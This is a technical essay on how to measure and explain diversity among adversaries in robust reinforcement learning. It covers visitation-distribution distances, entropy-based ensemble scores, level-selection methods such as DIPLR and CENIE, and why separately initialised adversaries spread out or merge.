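The choice can decide the result. Let x be a robot's distance in metres from the path it should follow, and suppose the agent corrects with a = −25x. A steady wind of b = 0.25 pushes the robot aside until a + b = 0, which happens at x = 0.01. A wind of −0.25 leaves it at x = −0.01. The action that the robot carries out is 0 in both cases and the positions are two centimetres apart, so on a coarse grid the two winds look identical. The agent's own actions are −0.25 and 0.25, and the winds are plainly different. (The exact distribution of states would also separate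 them, but the agent's steep response turns a tiny difference in position into one that is easy to measure.)

All the adversaries must face the same frozen agent, because both players affect which states an episode visits. If a researcher trains three agents, each with its own adversary, differences between the three visitation distributions may come entirely from the agents. Data logged during a single training run have the same problem, since the agent changes as it learns. The starting states and the amount of randomness in the agent's actions should also be the same for every adversary.

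Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, follow this rule when they compare training environments. At each iteration, their algorithm discards its stored trajectories and runs the current agent in every environment on its list. This takes extra simulation, but it keeps trajectories from earlier versions of the agent out of the comparison.

### From rollouts to a distribution

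A researcher can estimate the visitation distribution for each adversary from a set of rollouts, logging every step and giving step t the weight γᵗ. However, the steps within an episode are strongly correlated. To get independent samples, the researcher can stop each episode with probability 1 − γ at every step and keep only the last state-action pair. With γ = 0.99, each sample takes about 100 simulated steps.

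The simplest estimate divides the space into bins and counts the visits to each. It fails quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Ten dimensions with ten intervals each already give ten billion bins, and the state of MuJoCo's simulated humanoid has 376 dimensions.

Researchers often project state-action data to two dimensions. A popular method is t-SNE, which arranges points in a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) projects the state-action pairs from four training methods this way, lays a grid over the plane and measures the share of cells that each method reaches. A single visit is enough for a cell to count, so this percentage ignores how the agent divides its time among cells. It also rises with the number of samples. t-SNE does not reliably preserve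 large distances or densities, so a wide gap between two clouds of points does not mean that the underlying state-action pairs are far apart.

A density model avoids the projection. Teoh and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of K bell-shaped bumps, to the pairs that an agent has met so far. They try several values of K and keep the one whose clusters are tightest and best separated. A new environment gets the score

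novelty = −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(xⱼ),

where x₁, …, xₙ are the pairs that the agent meets there and p is the fitted density. The score is high when the pairs are unlikely under past experience.

This is a sensible way to look for unfamiliar experience, but it is a poor measure of the distance between adversaries because it also grows when the new visits are more spread out. Suppose one adversary keeps the robot in three regions for 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. A second adversary with the same distribution has a novelty of 0.64. A third, which always keeps the robot in the first region, has a novelty of only 0.22, even though its distribution differs from the first adversary's. Subtracting the entropy of the new visits, a measure of their spread, corrects this by giving 0 for the second adversary and 0.22 for the third.

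Nearest neighbours offer another estimate without bins. For each pair from adversary 1, let ρ be the distance to the closest other pair from adversary 1, and ν the distance to the closest pair from adversary 2. If the two adversaries lead to the same places, ρ and ν are similar. With n pairs from adversary 1, m from adversary 2 and D dimensions, an estimate of the KL divergence is

KL(d₁‖d₂) ≈ (D/n) Σⱼ log(νⱼ/ρⱼ) + log(m/(n − 1)).

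Correlated steps can make this estimate far too high. The closest neighbour of a step is usually the step just before or after it in the same episode. If consecutive steps are 0.01 apart and the nearest steps from different episodes are 0.1 apart, then in ten dimensions two batches of equal size from the same adversary have an estimated divergence of about 10 × log 10, or 23. Searching for neighbours only in other episodes removes most of the error.

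### Distances between two distributions

We can extend the three-region example to compare the common distances. Suppose adversary 1 keeps the robot in region 1 80% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time. Adversary 2 does the same with region 2, and adversary 3 with region 3. The regions lie in a row, one metre apart.

| Distance | Adversaries 1 and 2 | Adversaries 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
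| KL divergence | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, squared | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is Σ p log(p/q). It is infinite if q is zero anywhere p is not, which happens easily when one adversary sends the robot somewhere the other never does. Li, Varakantham and Li reject it for this reason and because it requires explicit estimates of both distributions.

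The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergence of each distribution from an even mixture of the two. It cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. But it equals log 2 for any two distributions that don't overlap, whether the visited states are a centimetre or a kilometre apart.

*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with agents that cross a 5 × 5 grid from the top left to the bottom right. Two routes follow the diagonal and a third follows the edge, so a person would call the diagonal routes similar. Computed on the agents' actions, the KL divergence was infinite and the Jensen-Shannon divergence was log 2, both between the two diagonal routes and between a diagonal route and the edge route. Another action-based measure was higher for the two diagonal routes (1/2) than for a diagonal route and the edge route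 (1/8). Measures on the visited states can fail too. By these divergences, two routes near the upper edge that share no cells are as far apart as two routes on opposite sides of the grid.

Maximum mean discrepancy looks for a function whose average differs as much as possible between the two distributions, within a permitted class of functions. For a class defined by a similarity k, its square has a simple form:

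MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)].

Here x and x′ are independent samples from one distribution, and y and y′ from the other. The table uses a similarity of 1 within a region and 0 between regions. If similarity fell gradually with distance, adversaries 1 and 3 would be further apart than 1 and 2, but the result would depend on the length scale, as it did for the determinant and the effective number.

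Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance*, apply this discrepancy to teams of agents exploring a task without adversaries. For mazes, they suggest describing each trajectory only by its sequence of positions (x, y) and ignoring the actions. This works for a maze, where only the route matters. If applied to adversaries, it would not distinguish a robot that falls on its face from one that falls on its back in the same place.

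The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. In the example, 0.7 of the probability has to move from region 1 to region 2, or twice as far to region 3. The distance can be computed directly from samples and remains informative when the distributions don't overlap. In Fu and colleagues' grid, it is 5.7 between the two diagonal routes and 11.3 between a diagonal route and the edge route, which agrees with how a person would judge them.

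To use the Wasserstein distance, the researcher has to define a distance between state-action pairs, even though a state may combine metres, radians and speeds. Two finite batches from the same adversary also have a positive Wasserstein distance, because their samples differ. One estimator of maximum mean discrepancy averages zero in that case if the samples are independent.

### The entropy identity

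*Keep Various Trajectories* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a method called TEEN, extends the comparison from two distributions to a whole group. It studies an ensemble of ten agents that explore one task together, with no adversaries, but its measure applies equally well to N adversaries that face one frozen agent.

The entropy of a distribution d is H(d) = −Σ d log d. It is zero if the agent always stays in one place and highest if the agent divides its time evenly. Let d̄ be the pooled distribution, the average of d₁, …, dₙ over all N adversaries. Then

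H(d̄) − average of H(dᵢ) = average of KL(dᵢ‖d̄).

The left side is the entropy of the pooled visitation distribution minus the average entropy of the adversaries' individual distributions. The right side is the average divergence of those individual distributions from the pooled one, which is why the score measures diversity. Each divergence is finite because every adversary contributes a share of 1/N to the pool. The score ranges from 0, when all the distributions are the same, to log N, when no two overlap. For two adversaries, it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

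In the example with three regions, the pooled distribution is even and has an entropy of 1.10 nats, while each adversary's own distribution has an entropy of 0.64. The score is the difference, 0.46, out of a possible 1.10. If the third adversary copies the first, the pooled distribution becomes 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10, its entropy drops to 0.92, and the score falls to 0.28.

The exponential of the score is an effective number of adversaries, much like the one based on similarities. It is 1.58 for the three different adversaries and 1.32 with the copy. The values are low because all three adversaries still share 30% of their visits.

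Pooled entropy alone would be a misleading measure of diversity. Three identical adversaries that spread the robot evenly over the three regions have a pooled entropy of 1.10 but a score of 0. Li, Gong and colleagues conclude that only a greater divergence between members can make an ensemble more diverse, but under their own identity, pooled entropy also rises when each member spreads the robot's visits more widely. They do warn that a larger ensemble need not be more diverse. Adding members raises the maximum score, log N, but the identity doesn't guarantee a higher score.

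Estimating the entropies directly is difficult in many dimensions, so TEEN uses a classifier. It draws a member at random, shows the classifier a single state-action pair from that member's visits, and has it estimate the probability q(i|s, a) that member i produced the pair. The score is at least

log N + E[log q(i|s, a)],

where i is the true member. A perfect classifier makes the two equal. In the example, the best classifier sees that the robot is in region 1 and assigns 80% to adversary 1 and 10% to each of the others. This gives 1.10 − 0.64 = 0.46. A more timid classifier that says 60%, 20% and 20% gives only 0.37.

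TEEN adds this quantity to the training objective with a weight α, so members earn a bonus for visiting state-action pairs that reveal which member is acting. On a simulated four-legged robot, a moderate weight produced higher returns than a weight of zero, but a large one led the agents to neglect the task's own reward. In the headline result, TEEN reached a return of 5,930 on this robot, compared with 5,142 for a single agent trained with TD3, the algorithm TEEN builds on. The comparison with α = 0 is more informative about diversity, because TEEN also averages value estimates across the ensemble, which could improve returns without any diversity.

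### Sampling noise and the same-adversary control

The entropy score has a serious weakness when a researcher estimates it by counting visits. Suppose three adversaries are identical, the space has 1,000 bins, and each adversary contributes 1,000 independent samples. The true score is 0. If the visits are evenly spread, each adversary will miss about 37% of the bins by chance. Each will miss a different set of bins, so the adversaries will seem to avoid different regions.

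A standard approximation puts a number on the error. An entropy estimated from n samples in B bins is too low by about (B − 1)/(2n). For each adversary that is 999/2,000, or 0.50. For the pool of 3,000 samples it is 999/6,000, or 0.17. The expected score is the difference:

(999 × 2)/(2 × 3,000) ≈ 0.33 nats.

Three identical adversaries would thus score higher than the 0.28 in the example where two of the three really differed. The approximation is meant for bins with many samples, but here each bin has only about one sample per adversary. A direct calculation gives about 0.39 if the visits are spread evenly over all 1,000 bins. The error is smaller if the robot keeps to a few bins, because only the bins it can reach matter.

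Correlated steps increase the error further. With 100 bins and 3,000 logged steps, the formula gives an error of 0.03. If the robot stays in a bin for ten steps at a time, the log contains only 300 separate visits, and the error is ten times as large. In the extreme case, the starting position determines the whole episode, and the number of independent observations is the number of episodes.

A control with a single adversary shows how large the error is in practice:

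1. Freeze the agent and the adversaries, and fix the bins, the distance and the number of episodes.
2. Collect the same number of episodes from every adversary and calculate the score.
3. Take one adversary and collect as many batches as there are adversaries, each of the same size as before but with its own random seed for the rollouts.
4. Score these batches as if each came from a different adversary.
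5. Repeat the last two steps many times, using each adversary in turn.

If the population scores 0.35 and the controls range from 0.30 to 0.40, the visits provide no evidence of diversity, but if the controls stay below 0.05, nearly all of the 0.35 reflects differences between the adversaries. The control works for every distance and for plots, where a panel with several batches from one adversary shows how different two clouds of points can look by chance.

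A variant that needs less compute shuffles the adversaries' labels among existing episodes and recalculates the score. It has to shuffle the labels by whole episode, because shuffling them by step spreads each episode over all the adversaries. That removes the effect of correlation within episodes, so the control greatly understates the differences between adversaries that chance alone can produce.

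Testing the classifier on new episodes avoids the upward error. If the adversaries are identical, nothing it learned in training helps it tell them apart in new episodes, so log N + E[log q] is at most 0 on average. Here, too, the researcher has to hold back whole episodes. If steps from one episode appear in both the training and test data, the classifier can recognise the episode and will seem to recognise the adversary.

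Passing the control proves only that some difference exists. Separately initialised networks are almost never identical, so any two adversaries will pass with enough rollouts. Judging the size of the score still requires a comparison, for example with the score between one adversary and its own version from a few updates earlier.

Varying only the rollout seed also misses the variation between training runs. Li, Gong and colleagues support their claim of wider exploration with a t-SNE plot of the states each method visited in ten episodes. All the methods trained with the same seed, and the plot shows them halfway through training. Another run of the same method might have covered a different area. The paper on Stein variational policy gradient, a method that treats agents as particles, also uses visitation plots as evidence.

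### What similar and different visits can mean

Adversaries can differ even when their state-action visitation distributions are similar, because the agent may be cancelling their effects. It did this with the two winds, keeping the robot within two centimetres of its path under both.

How far a disturbance spreads depends on the agent as well as the adversary. *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments* (2021) compares the states that one policy visits in two environments, using the Wasserstein distance at each time step. The proof relies on a constant L, where moving the current state by a distance c shifts the next-state distribution by at most L·c. If two adversaries acting in the same state produce next states that are δ apart, the state distributions after t steps are at most δ(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) apart. This bound stays below 2δ when L is 0.5, but exceeds 1,100δ after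 50 steps when L is 1.1.

An agent that steadies itself quickly has a small L, so its visits are nearly the same against every adversary. If the adversaries' visits grow more alike during a run, either the adversaries have collapsed into similar behavior or the agent has learned to withstand them all. Running the final adversaries against an early version of the agent, or against one trained without adversaries, helps distinguish the two cases, as does recording the adversaries' own actions. The choice of agents also affects return distances, for much the same reason.

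Two adversaries can produce different visitation distributions while exploiting the same weakness. For example, a walking robot might be unable to recover when its left knee locks. One adversary locks the knee after two metres and another after twenty. The robot then spends the rest of each episode lying in a different place, so if the state includes the distance travelled, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions comes close to its maximum. Yet an agent that learns to recover from a locked knee defeats both adversaries.

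Leaving the distance travelled out of the state would fix this example, but the researcher would have to know beforehand that it was irrelevant. The two adversaries could also target the knee in different ways, one with a push and the other with a slippery floor. A more direct test is to train a copy of the agent against one adversary and then measure its return against the other. If the second adversary has lost most of its effect, the two probably exploited the same weakness, although the extra training may also have made the agent steadier in general.

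Some differences have no consequences, as with the adversaries that only wave a robot's arms. Fu and colleagues describe a simulated football team in which one player stands idle at the back while the others attack. If the idle player takes random actions, diversity measured from actions is high, but the team's strategy is unchanged.

### Visitation measures for choosing environments

Researchers have developed visitation measures furthest in unsupervised environment design, where a "teacher" algorithm picks training environments, called levels, for a "student" agent. A teacher that picks the levels with the lowest returns is an adversary in the usual sense, but it tends to pick levels that no agent could solve. Most teachers instead pick levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the student's own. They have to estimate regret because the best possible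 return is normally unknown.

High regret does not prevent duplicates. A teacher can fill its list with ten mazes that are hard for the same reason, and after training on one of them the student gains little from the other nine. Li, Varakantham and Li designed Diversity Induced Prioritized Level Replay (DIPLR) to avoid this:

1. Keep a list of levels and run the current student on each of them.
2. Half the time, generate a random new level, run the student on it without training, and measure the Wasserstein distance between its visits and those on every listed level.
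3. Take the smallest of these distances as the level's diversity.
4. Combine the rank for diversity with the rank for regret. Add the level if it beats one on the list, and drop the level with the lowest priority.
5. The rest of the time, draw a level from the list according to the same priorities and train the student on it.

(The visitation formula in their paper has the factor 1 − γ but not the weights γᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps its values would add up to 10.)

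They decided against measuring the distance between the levels' parameters. In their walking task, eight parameters set the roughness of the ground and the range of sizes for gaps, stumps and stairs, but the generator places the obstacles at random. Two levels with the same parameters can therefore be quite different for the student.

Teoh and colleagues object that DIPLR compares a level only with the others on the present list, so a level can count as diverse although the student practised everything in it long ago. They also criticise the cost of computing a distance for every pair. (They describe the growth in cost as exponential, but n levels have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a population of five adversaries has only ten.)

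CENIE uses the Gaussian mixture and the novelty score to compare the state-action pairs visited on a new level with all of the student's recent experience. That experience comes from earlier versions of the student. Using it would be a mistake when comparing adversaries, but it is appropriate here because the aim is to find what this student has yet to encounter. CENIE discards the oldest pairs, so states the student has not met for a long time can become novel again.

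DIPLR and CENIE can disagree about a level. Suppose one level sends the student to the left, another to the right, and a third to each side half the time. DIPLR gives the third level a positive distance from both others, but it adds nothing new under CENIE. The same question arises for a population of adversaries if one member only mixes the behaviour of two others.

Teoh and colleagues tested both methods on a car-racing task. The students trained on random tracks and then drove on 20 imitations of Formula One circuits. The table gives the mean return over the circuits, from five training runs per method.

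| Method | How it chose the training tracks | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Lowest return | 99 ± 92 |
| Domain randomisation | At random | 214 ± 115 |
| PLR⊥ | Regret | 392 ± 28 |
| CENIE without regret | Novelty of visits | 465 ± 42 |
| DIPLR | Distance between visits, and regret | 499 ± 20 |
| CENIE with PLR⊥ | Novelty of visits, and regret | 553 ± 32 |

Choosing levels by visits alone did better than choosing by regret alone, and combining the two did better than either. The first result did not hold in Teoh and colleagues' walking task, where novelty alone was about as good as PLR⊥ and worse than ACCEL, a teacher that starts with easy levels and makes small changes to those with high regret. But Li, Varakantham and Li reported that choosing by their own distance measure alone beat PLR⊥ on five of six walking tests.

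These experiments show that differences in visits can be useful for choosing what an agent trains on. Both teachers explicitly reward difference, so the experiments provide no evidence about adversaries that merely start from different random weights.

Both teachers also rely on noisy estimates. A rule that favours the largest measured distance will sometimes pick a level because a few of its rollouts were unusual by chance. Applying the same-adversary control to a single level instead of a single adversary would show how often this happens.

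Wider coverage did not reliably go with better performance either. In the walking task, CENIE raised the share of occupied cells in the t-SNE plane from 43.4% to 55.3% for PLR⊥ and from 42.5% to 47.6% for ACCEL, and the students did better in both cases. But students trained with ACCEL did better on new terrain than those trained with PLR⊥, despite their lower coverage. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the gradual rise in difficulty under ACCEL helped its students learn more from what they encountered.

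## Why differently initialised adversaries spread out or merge

Without a diversity term, the adversaries in a population start with random differences, and each update can enlarge or shrink those differences. The outcome depends mainly on how quickly the agent adapts to the adversaries and how small changes to them affect its return.

### The population objective and Lemma 3

RAP's objective has the same value as the single-adversary objective, because n copies of the worst adversary already minimise the average return:

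min over φ₁, …, φₙ of (1/n) Σᵢ R(θ, φᵢ) = min over φ of R(θ, φ).

This holds for every θ, so the best agent is also the same as with a single adversary.

Lemma 3 in the paper by Dong and colleagues gives the same equality for an agent that faces only the most harmful of m learned adversaries. The smallest of the m returns belongs to a permitted adversary, so it is never below the true minimum, and it equals that minimum if the group contains a worst adversary. Only one member therefore has to be a worst adversary, and the other m − 1 can be any permitted adversaries, whereas the average equals the minimum only if all m are worst adversaries.

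The argument also applies to the average over the k most harmful adversaries, which Dong and colleagues use in their algorithm. They introduced it to make the agent less pessimistic, since the agent then trains against milder adversaries as well as the worst one. If the adversaries solved their problem exactly, however, all k would be worst-case adversaries and the average would again equal the worst case. The average therefore reduces pessimism only while some adversaries have not reached the worst case. The algorithm helps to preserve some of these by updating only the three most harmful of its ten adversaries in each round.

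All of these equalities assume that the agent moves first and the adversaries respond. If the adversaries moved first, identical copies would be a poor choice. In the table of gaits and winds, if every adversary blows from the north, the robot can lean north and get a return of 10, but an even split between north and south limits it to 7. In real training, both sides change a little at every iteration instead of one moving first, so whether adversaries benefit from being different depends on how training unfolds.

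### A local rule for two nearby adversaries

Let the cost c(θ, φ) be −R(θ, φ), so that adversaries try to climb it. Suppose that two of them have parameters φ and φ + δ and follow the gradient of c in small steps. The difference between them changes at the rate

dδ/dt = ∇c(θ, φ + δ) − ∇c(θ, φ) ≈ Hδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of c with respect to φ. With a single parameter, H is a number h, and the difference is multiplied by e^(ht) after time t. For h = −2 it shrinks to 14% of its size in one unit of time, and for h = 2 it grows more than sevenfold.

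The two adversaries merge near a strict maximum of the cost, where the curvature is negative in every direction, but they separate along any direction of positive curvature. Where the cost is saddle-shaped, they move closer together in one direction and farther apart in another.

Where the curvature is zero, the difference does not change. Zero curvature is common in neural networks. For example, if a hidden unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Two adversaries can therefore keep different weights after their behaviour has merged. The approximation also requires δ to be small, but separately initialised networks usually start with weights that are far apart.

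The agent's movement adds no term to the rule, because both adversaries face the same agent at each moment. It still has an effect because it changes H and the direction of the gradient.

### Illustration: wind and counterforce

In an invented example of this rule, the wind is a number φ between −1 and 1, the agent applies a constant counterforce θ, and the cost is (θ + φ)². The max-min choice is θ = 0, with a worst-case cost of 1. The cost's curvature in φ is 2 everywhere, so two different winds always move apart until one of them reaches its bound.

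Suppose that the agent reacts instantly and always plays θ = −mean(φ), which minimises its average cost over the population. Each adversary then moves at the rate

dφᵢ/dt = 2(θ + φᵢ) = 2(φᵢ − mean).

Three adversaries that start at 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 have a mean of 0.067, so the first two move up and the third moves down. The third reaches −1 when the others are at 0.28 and 0.92. Both are still above the mean, so they continue to 1. With the adversaries at 1, 1 and −1, the agent plays θ = −1/3. Its cost is 0.44 against a wind of 1 but 1.78 against a wind of −1.

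The next table compares several final populations. If the larger group makes up a share s of the population, the worst-case cost is 4s².

| Final winds | Counterforce θ | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | −0.2 | 1.44 |
| 1, 1, −1 | −0.33 | 1.78 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, −1 | −0.6 | 2.56 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 |

The last row describes a lone adversary that reached its bound before the agent cancelled it. If the agent had cancelled it from the start, the slope of the cost would have been zero and the adversary would never have moved. For example, a lone wind that starts at 0.1 stays there, the agent plays −0.1, and the worst-case cost is 1.21, which is lower than the 1.78 the agent gets from training against three widely spread adversaries. Diverse adversaries can still be present in the wrong proportions, and training against them can then leave the agent with a worse strategy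 than training against one weak adversary.

The population 1, 1, −1 stays unbalanced. With θ = −1/3, moving either adversary from 1 to −1 would raise the agent's cost from 0.44 to 1.78. But the cost falls to zero at φ = 1/3 on the way, so the gradient keeps both adversaries at 1. A particle method that also adjusts the weights could bring the agent back to θ = 0 by raising the probability of the lone south wind from 1/3 to 1/2. RAP cannot do this because it keeps every weight at 1/n.

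### How quickly the agent reacts

Two winds that start at 0.1 and 0.3, with the agent at θ = 0, can end up together or opposed, depending on the agent's speed.

If the agent never moves, both winds increase to the bound of 1. They merge even though the curvature is positive throughout, because the stronger wind stops at the bound and the weaker one catches up. A real population of adversaries can collapse in the same way if all its members push in one direction as hard as they are allowed to.

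If the agent follows its own gradient at the same rate as the adversaries follow theirs, its counterforce soon exceeds the weaker wind. That adversary can then do more harm by reversing, so it ends at −1 while the other ends at 1. The agent returns to θ = 0, where its worst-case cost is 1. If the agent moves only a tenth as fast, both winds reach 1 before the counterforce has grown enough to reverse either. The agent slowly approaches θ = −1, where its worst-case cost is 4.

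Vinitsky and colleagues describe this effect in words when they say that overfitting to one adversary opens a niche for another. The example makes the claim more precise. When the agent always plays its best reply, the adversaries climb the sum of their squared distances from the mean, although no diversity term appears in their objective. For a general cost, they climb

V(φ₁, …, φₙ) = min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ c(θ, φᵢ).

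This follows because a small change in the agent's best reply has no first-order effect on its average cost. V is at least the average cost the agent would have if it could choose a separate best reply to each adversary, and it is strictly higher unless one reply is best against all of them. Adversaries facing a quick agent therefore gain by requiring incompatible replies, which is a more useful kind of difference than distance between weights.

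The result has two limitations. The adversaries still increase V by local steps, so they can stop at a poor arrangement like 1, 1, −1. Also, an agent in deep reinforcement learning never plays an exact best reply.

In RAP, the agent learns somewhat faster than each adversary because it learns from all the rollouts, while each adversary learns only from its own. With five adversaries, the agent takes about five times as many gradient steps as each of them if all the networks use the same minibatch size and number of passes over their data. Adding adversaries would then also make the agent relatively faster, which favours separation in this example. Vinitsky and colleagues varied the number of adversaries but report no experiment that varied the two speeds separately.

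### Merging with a single failure mode

Vinitsky and colleagues expect identical adversaries when a task has only one failure mode. A change to the example reproduces this case. Subtract k(φ − 0.5)² from the cost, so that winds near 0.5 do extra harm whatever the agent does. The new term doesn't contain θ, so the agent's best reply is still −mean(φ), but the difference between two adversaries now follows

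dδ/dt = (2 − 2k)δ.

For k = 0.5 the adversaries separate at half the previous rate, and for k above 1 they merge. With k = 2, every adversary converges to 0.5 and the agent to −0.5. Any other wind would harm this agent less, and θ = −0.5 is also the max-min choice, so a single adversary would have been enough.

A collapsed population therefore doesn't always mean that training failed. To tell whether training failed, a researcher has to look for harmful adversaries outside the population, for instance by training new ones against the frozen agent.

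The number of failure modes also depends on the agent, not just the task. Without the extra term, an agent at θ = 0 is equally vulnerable to strong winds from either side. An agent at θ = −1 is vulnerable only to winds from one side, because it cancels the strongest wind from the other.

### Several maxima and the number of adversaries

In a realistic task, the cost probably has several local maxima even against a fixed agent. The basin of a maximum is the set of starting points from which gradient ascent leads to it. If there are K basins, and each adversary starts in any of them with equal probability, then a given maximum escapes all n adversaries with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. The expected number of maxima that the population finds is

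K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ).

If K = 5 maxima are equally likely to be found, n = 3 independently initialised adversaries find 2.44 different maxima on average. All three find different maxima 48% of the time and the same one 4% of the time. Five adversaries find 3.36 of the five maxima on average, and finding all five takes an average of 11.4 starts.

Adversaries find the most distinct maxima, on average, when the basins are equal in size. If one basin covers 80% of the starting points and four others cover 5% each, three adversaries find only 1.56 maxima on average, and five find 1.90. A larger basin does not necessarily lead to a more harmful maximum. If the most harmful maximum has one of the small basins, ten starts will miss it more often than not.

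This is the same calculation as in Theorem 2, except that adversaries that learn only have to land in the basin of the worst adversary, while fixed random ones have to land very close to it. It supports Dong and colleagues' argument that one adversary trained by gradient steps may get stuck in a local optimum and that several are less likely to do so. Vinitsky and colleagues mention the similar possibility that a population is more likely to include a strong adversary, but concede that they have no compelling theory of why several adversaries help. Under RAP, though, the agent would meet that one strong adversary in only 1/n of its episodes.

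The formula assumes that the adversaries start independently and that the agent's policy stays fixed. If three of five adversaries converge to the same maximum, the agent faces that attack in 60% of its episodes and will probably learn to resist it. The three may then move to another maximum, but because they start from the same place, they can easily end up together again.

The adversaries' initial policies may also be less varied than the formula assumes. Programmers often give the last layer of a policy network very small initial weights, so all new adversaries apply almost no force. If zero force lies well inside one basin, every adversary starts in that basin, however different their hidden layers are.

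If zero force lies on the border between two basins, tiny initial differences are enough to separate the adversaries. With a curvature of 2, a difference of 0.1 grows to 1 in 1.2 units of time, and a difference of 0.001 takes only about three times as long (3.5 units). But the whole population can drift to one side in that time, as the two winds did against the slow agent.

### Jitter around one maximum

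Adversaries at the same maximum never coincide exactly, because each estimates its gradient from a limited number of noisy episodes. Their scatter around the peak can look like diversity. Let h now be the size of the downward curvature at the maximum φ*, and let D be the strength of the noise:

dφ = −h(φ − φ*) dt + √(2D) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the standard model of accumulated random shocks. In the long run, the variance of φ is D/h, or noise strength over curvature. For D = 0.01 and h = 4, the standard deviation is 0.05. On a much flatter peak with h = 0.04, it is 0.5.

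The scatter lowers the average harm by h/2 times the variance, which is D/2 for either peak. The adversaries on the flat peak are ten times as far apart as those on the sharp one, yet the average harm falls by 0.005 in both cases. Adversaries on the same peak can therefore have widely spread parameters while nearly all of them do the same harm.

Population size also affects jitter. For plain gradient steps with learning rate η and noise of variance s² in each gradient estimate, D is about ηs²/2. With five adversaries instead of one, each has a fifth as many episodes per update, so s² and the variance of the scatter are both five times as large. The larger population will then seem more varied by any distance on parameters, even if all five adversaries are at the same maximum.

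Further training can distinguish adversaries that differ only because of training noise from those at different maxima. The researcher freezes the agent and keeps training the adversaries with larger batches and a falling learning rate. Adversaries that share a maximum move closer together, while those at different maxima stay apart.

For physical parameters such as friction, a quicker test is to try a setting halfway between two adversaries. If it is about as harmful as both, they probably share a peak. If it is much less harmful, a valley separates them. The test does not carry over directly to networks, because averaging the weights of two networks makes little sense when their hidden units are in different orders.

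### Different starts and different functions

There is some evidence on whether randomly initialised neural networks learn distinct functions, mostly from image classifiers. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks from several random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared each pair of networks by the angle between their weight vectors and by the share of images they labelled differently. Networks from different starts had nearly orthogonal weights and disagreed about many more images than successive snapshots from a single training run did.

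Fort and colleagues also generated variants of a trained network by moving its weights in random directions, switching off random units, or drawing new weights from a Gaussian fitted to the weights from the last part of training. These variants, the classifier's version of jitter, often had very different weights from the original but made similar predictions. None of these methods reached the functions found by training from a new random start. The gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

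*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) emphasises similarity more, citing findings that networks from different starts usually have similar decision boundaries and agree on a large fraction of the data. This is compatible with the earlier results, because two classifiers that are each 90% accurate must both be right on at least 80% of the images and so can disagree on at most 20%. Fort and colleagues allow for this by dividing the disagreement by the error rate. Their networks differ mainly on the images that at least one of them gets wrong.

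The 2022 paper also tests whether separately trained networks lie in the same valley of the loss once their hidden units are in a matching order. It finds that fully connected networks share a valley even before training, but that a notable barrier remains between convolutional networks, the usual choice for images. The fully connected case is closer to adversarial training for robots, where policies are usually small networks of that kind. Two networks in the same valley can still compute different functions, however. Fort and colleagues cite earlier evidence that predictions can change considerably along a path where the loss stays low.

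It is unclear how far this applies to adversaries. They have more room to differ than classifiers do, because a classifier has a correct label for every training image, which fixes most of its outputs, while an adversary has no correct force to match in each state. Much of that difference may be irrelevant, however, because many forces barely affect the agent. The agent also adapts to its adversaries, whereas a classifier's dataset doesn't adapt to its mistakes. The experiments make it plausible that separately initialised adversaries will be different functions, but they provide little evidence about whether those functions will exploit different weaknesses.

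### Shared data and shared targets

The adversaries all have the same reward, −r, so they could pool their episodes instead of each learning only from its own. Experiments with ensembles of agents suggest that pooling could make the adversaries more alike, though the evidence is mixed.

Peng, Sun and Zhou (2020), in *Non-local Policy Optimization via Diversity-regularized Collaborative Exploration*, trained teams of five agents on simulated robots. Each agent acts in its own copy of the task, and all five learn from the combined data. They argue that the agents will inevitably become identical over time unless something keeps them apart, because a learned policy depends heavily on its training data.

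Peng and colleagues explain the process with two policies, A and B, that choose different but equally good actions in the same state. When A learns from the combined data, it raises the probability of B's action as well as its own. A Gaussian policy has only one peak, so it has to widen to cover both actions. If A's actions centre on −0.5 and B's on 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single Gaussian fitted to all the actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.51. If both policies fit the combined data in this way, they become identical and centre on an action that neither had favoured.

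When Peng and colleagues removed their diversity term, the spread of the agents' actions tended to grow, as this explanation predicts. They did not report the distance between the agents, so the claim that the agents become identical has not been tested directly. The team without the diversity term also performed considerably better than a single agent, and adding the term brought a relatively small gain. Peng and colleagues attribute the team's advantage without the term to different random starts, but this advantage would be surprising if the agents had become identical early in training.

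*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that agents trained on shared data can stay different. Lin and colleagues trained ensembles of ten agents, with separate networks and a shared store of experience, on 55 Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks. In many of the games, letting the ten agents vote on each action scored much higher than letting one randomly chosen agent play. Voting could not have helped if all ten had always chosen the same action.

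In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on exactly the same batches of data, but one agent had generated 90% of the data and the other 10%. The second agent scored much lower across the Atari games, so identical data did not produce identical policies. The experiment also shows that an agent learns poorly from data that mostly reflects another agent's choices. Adversaries that pooled their data might have the same problem, which would make each of them weaker.

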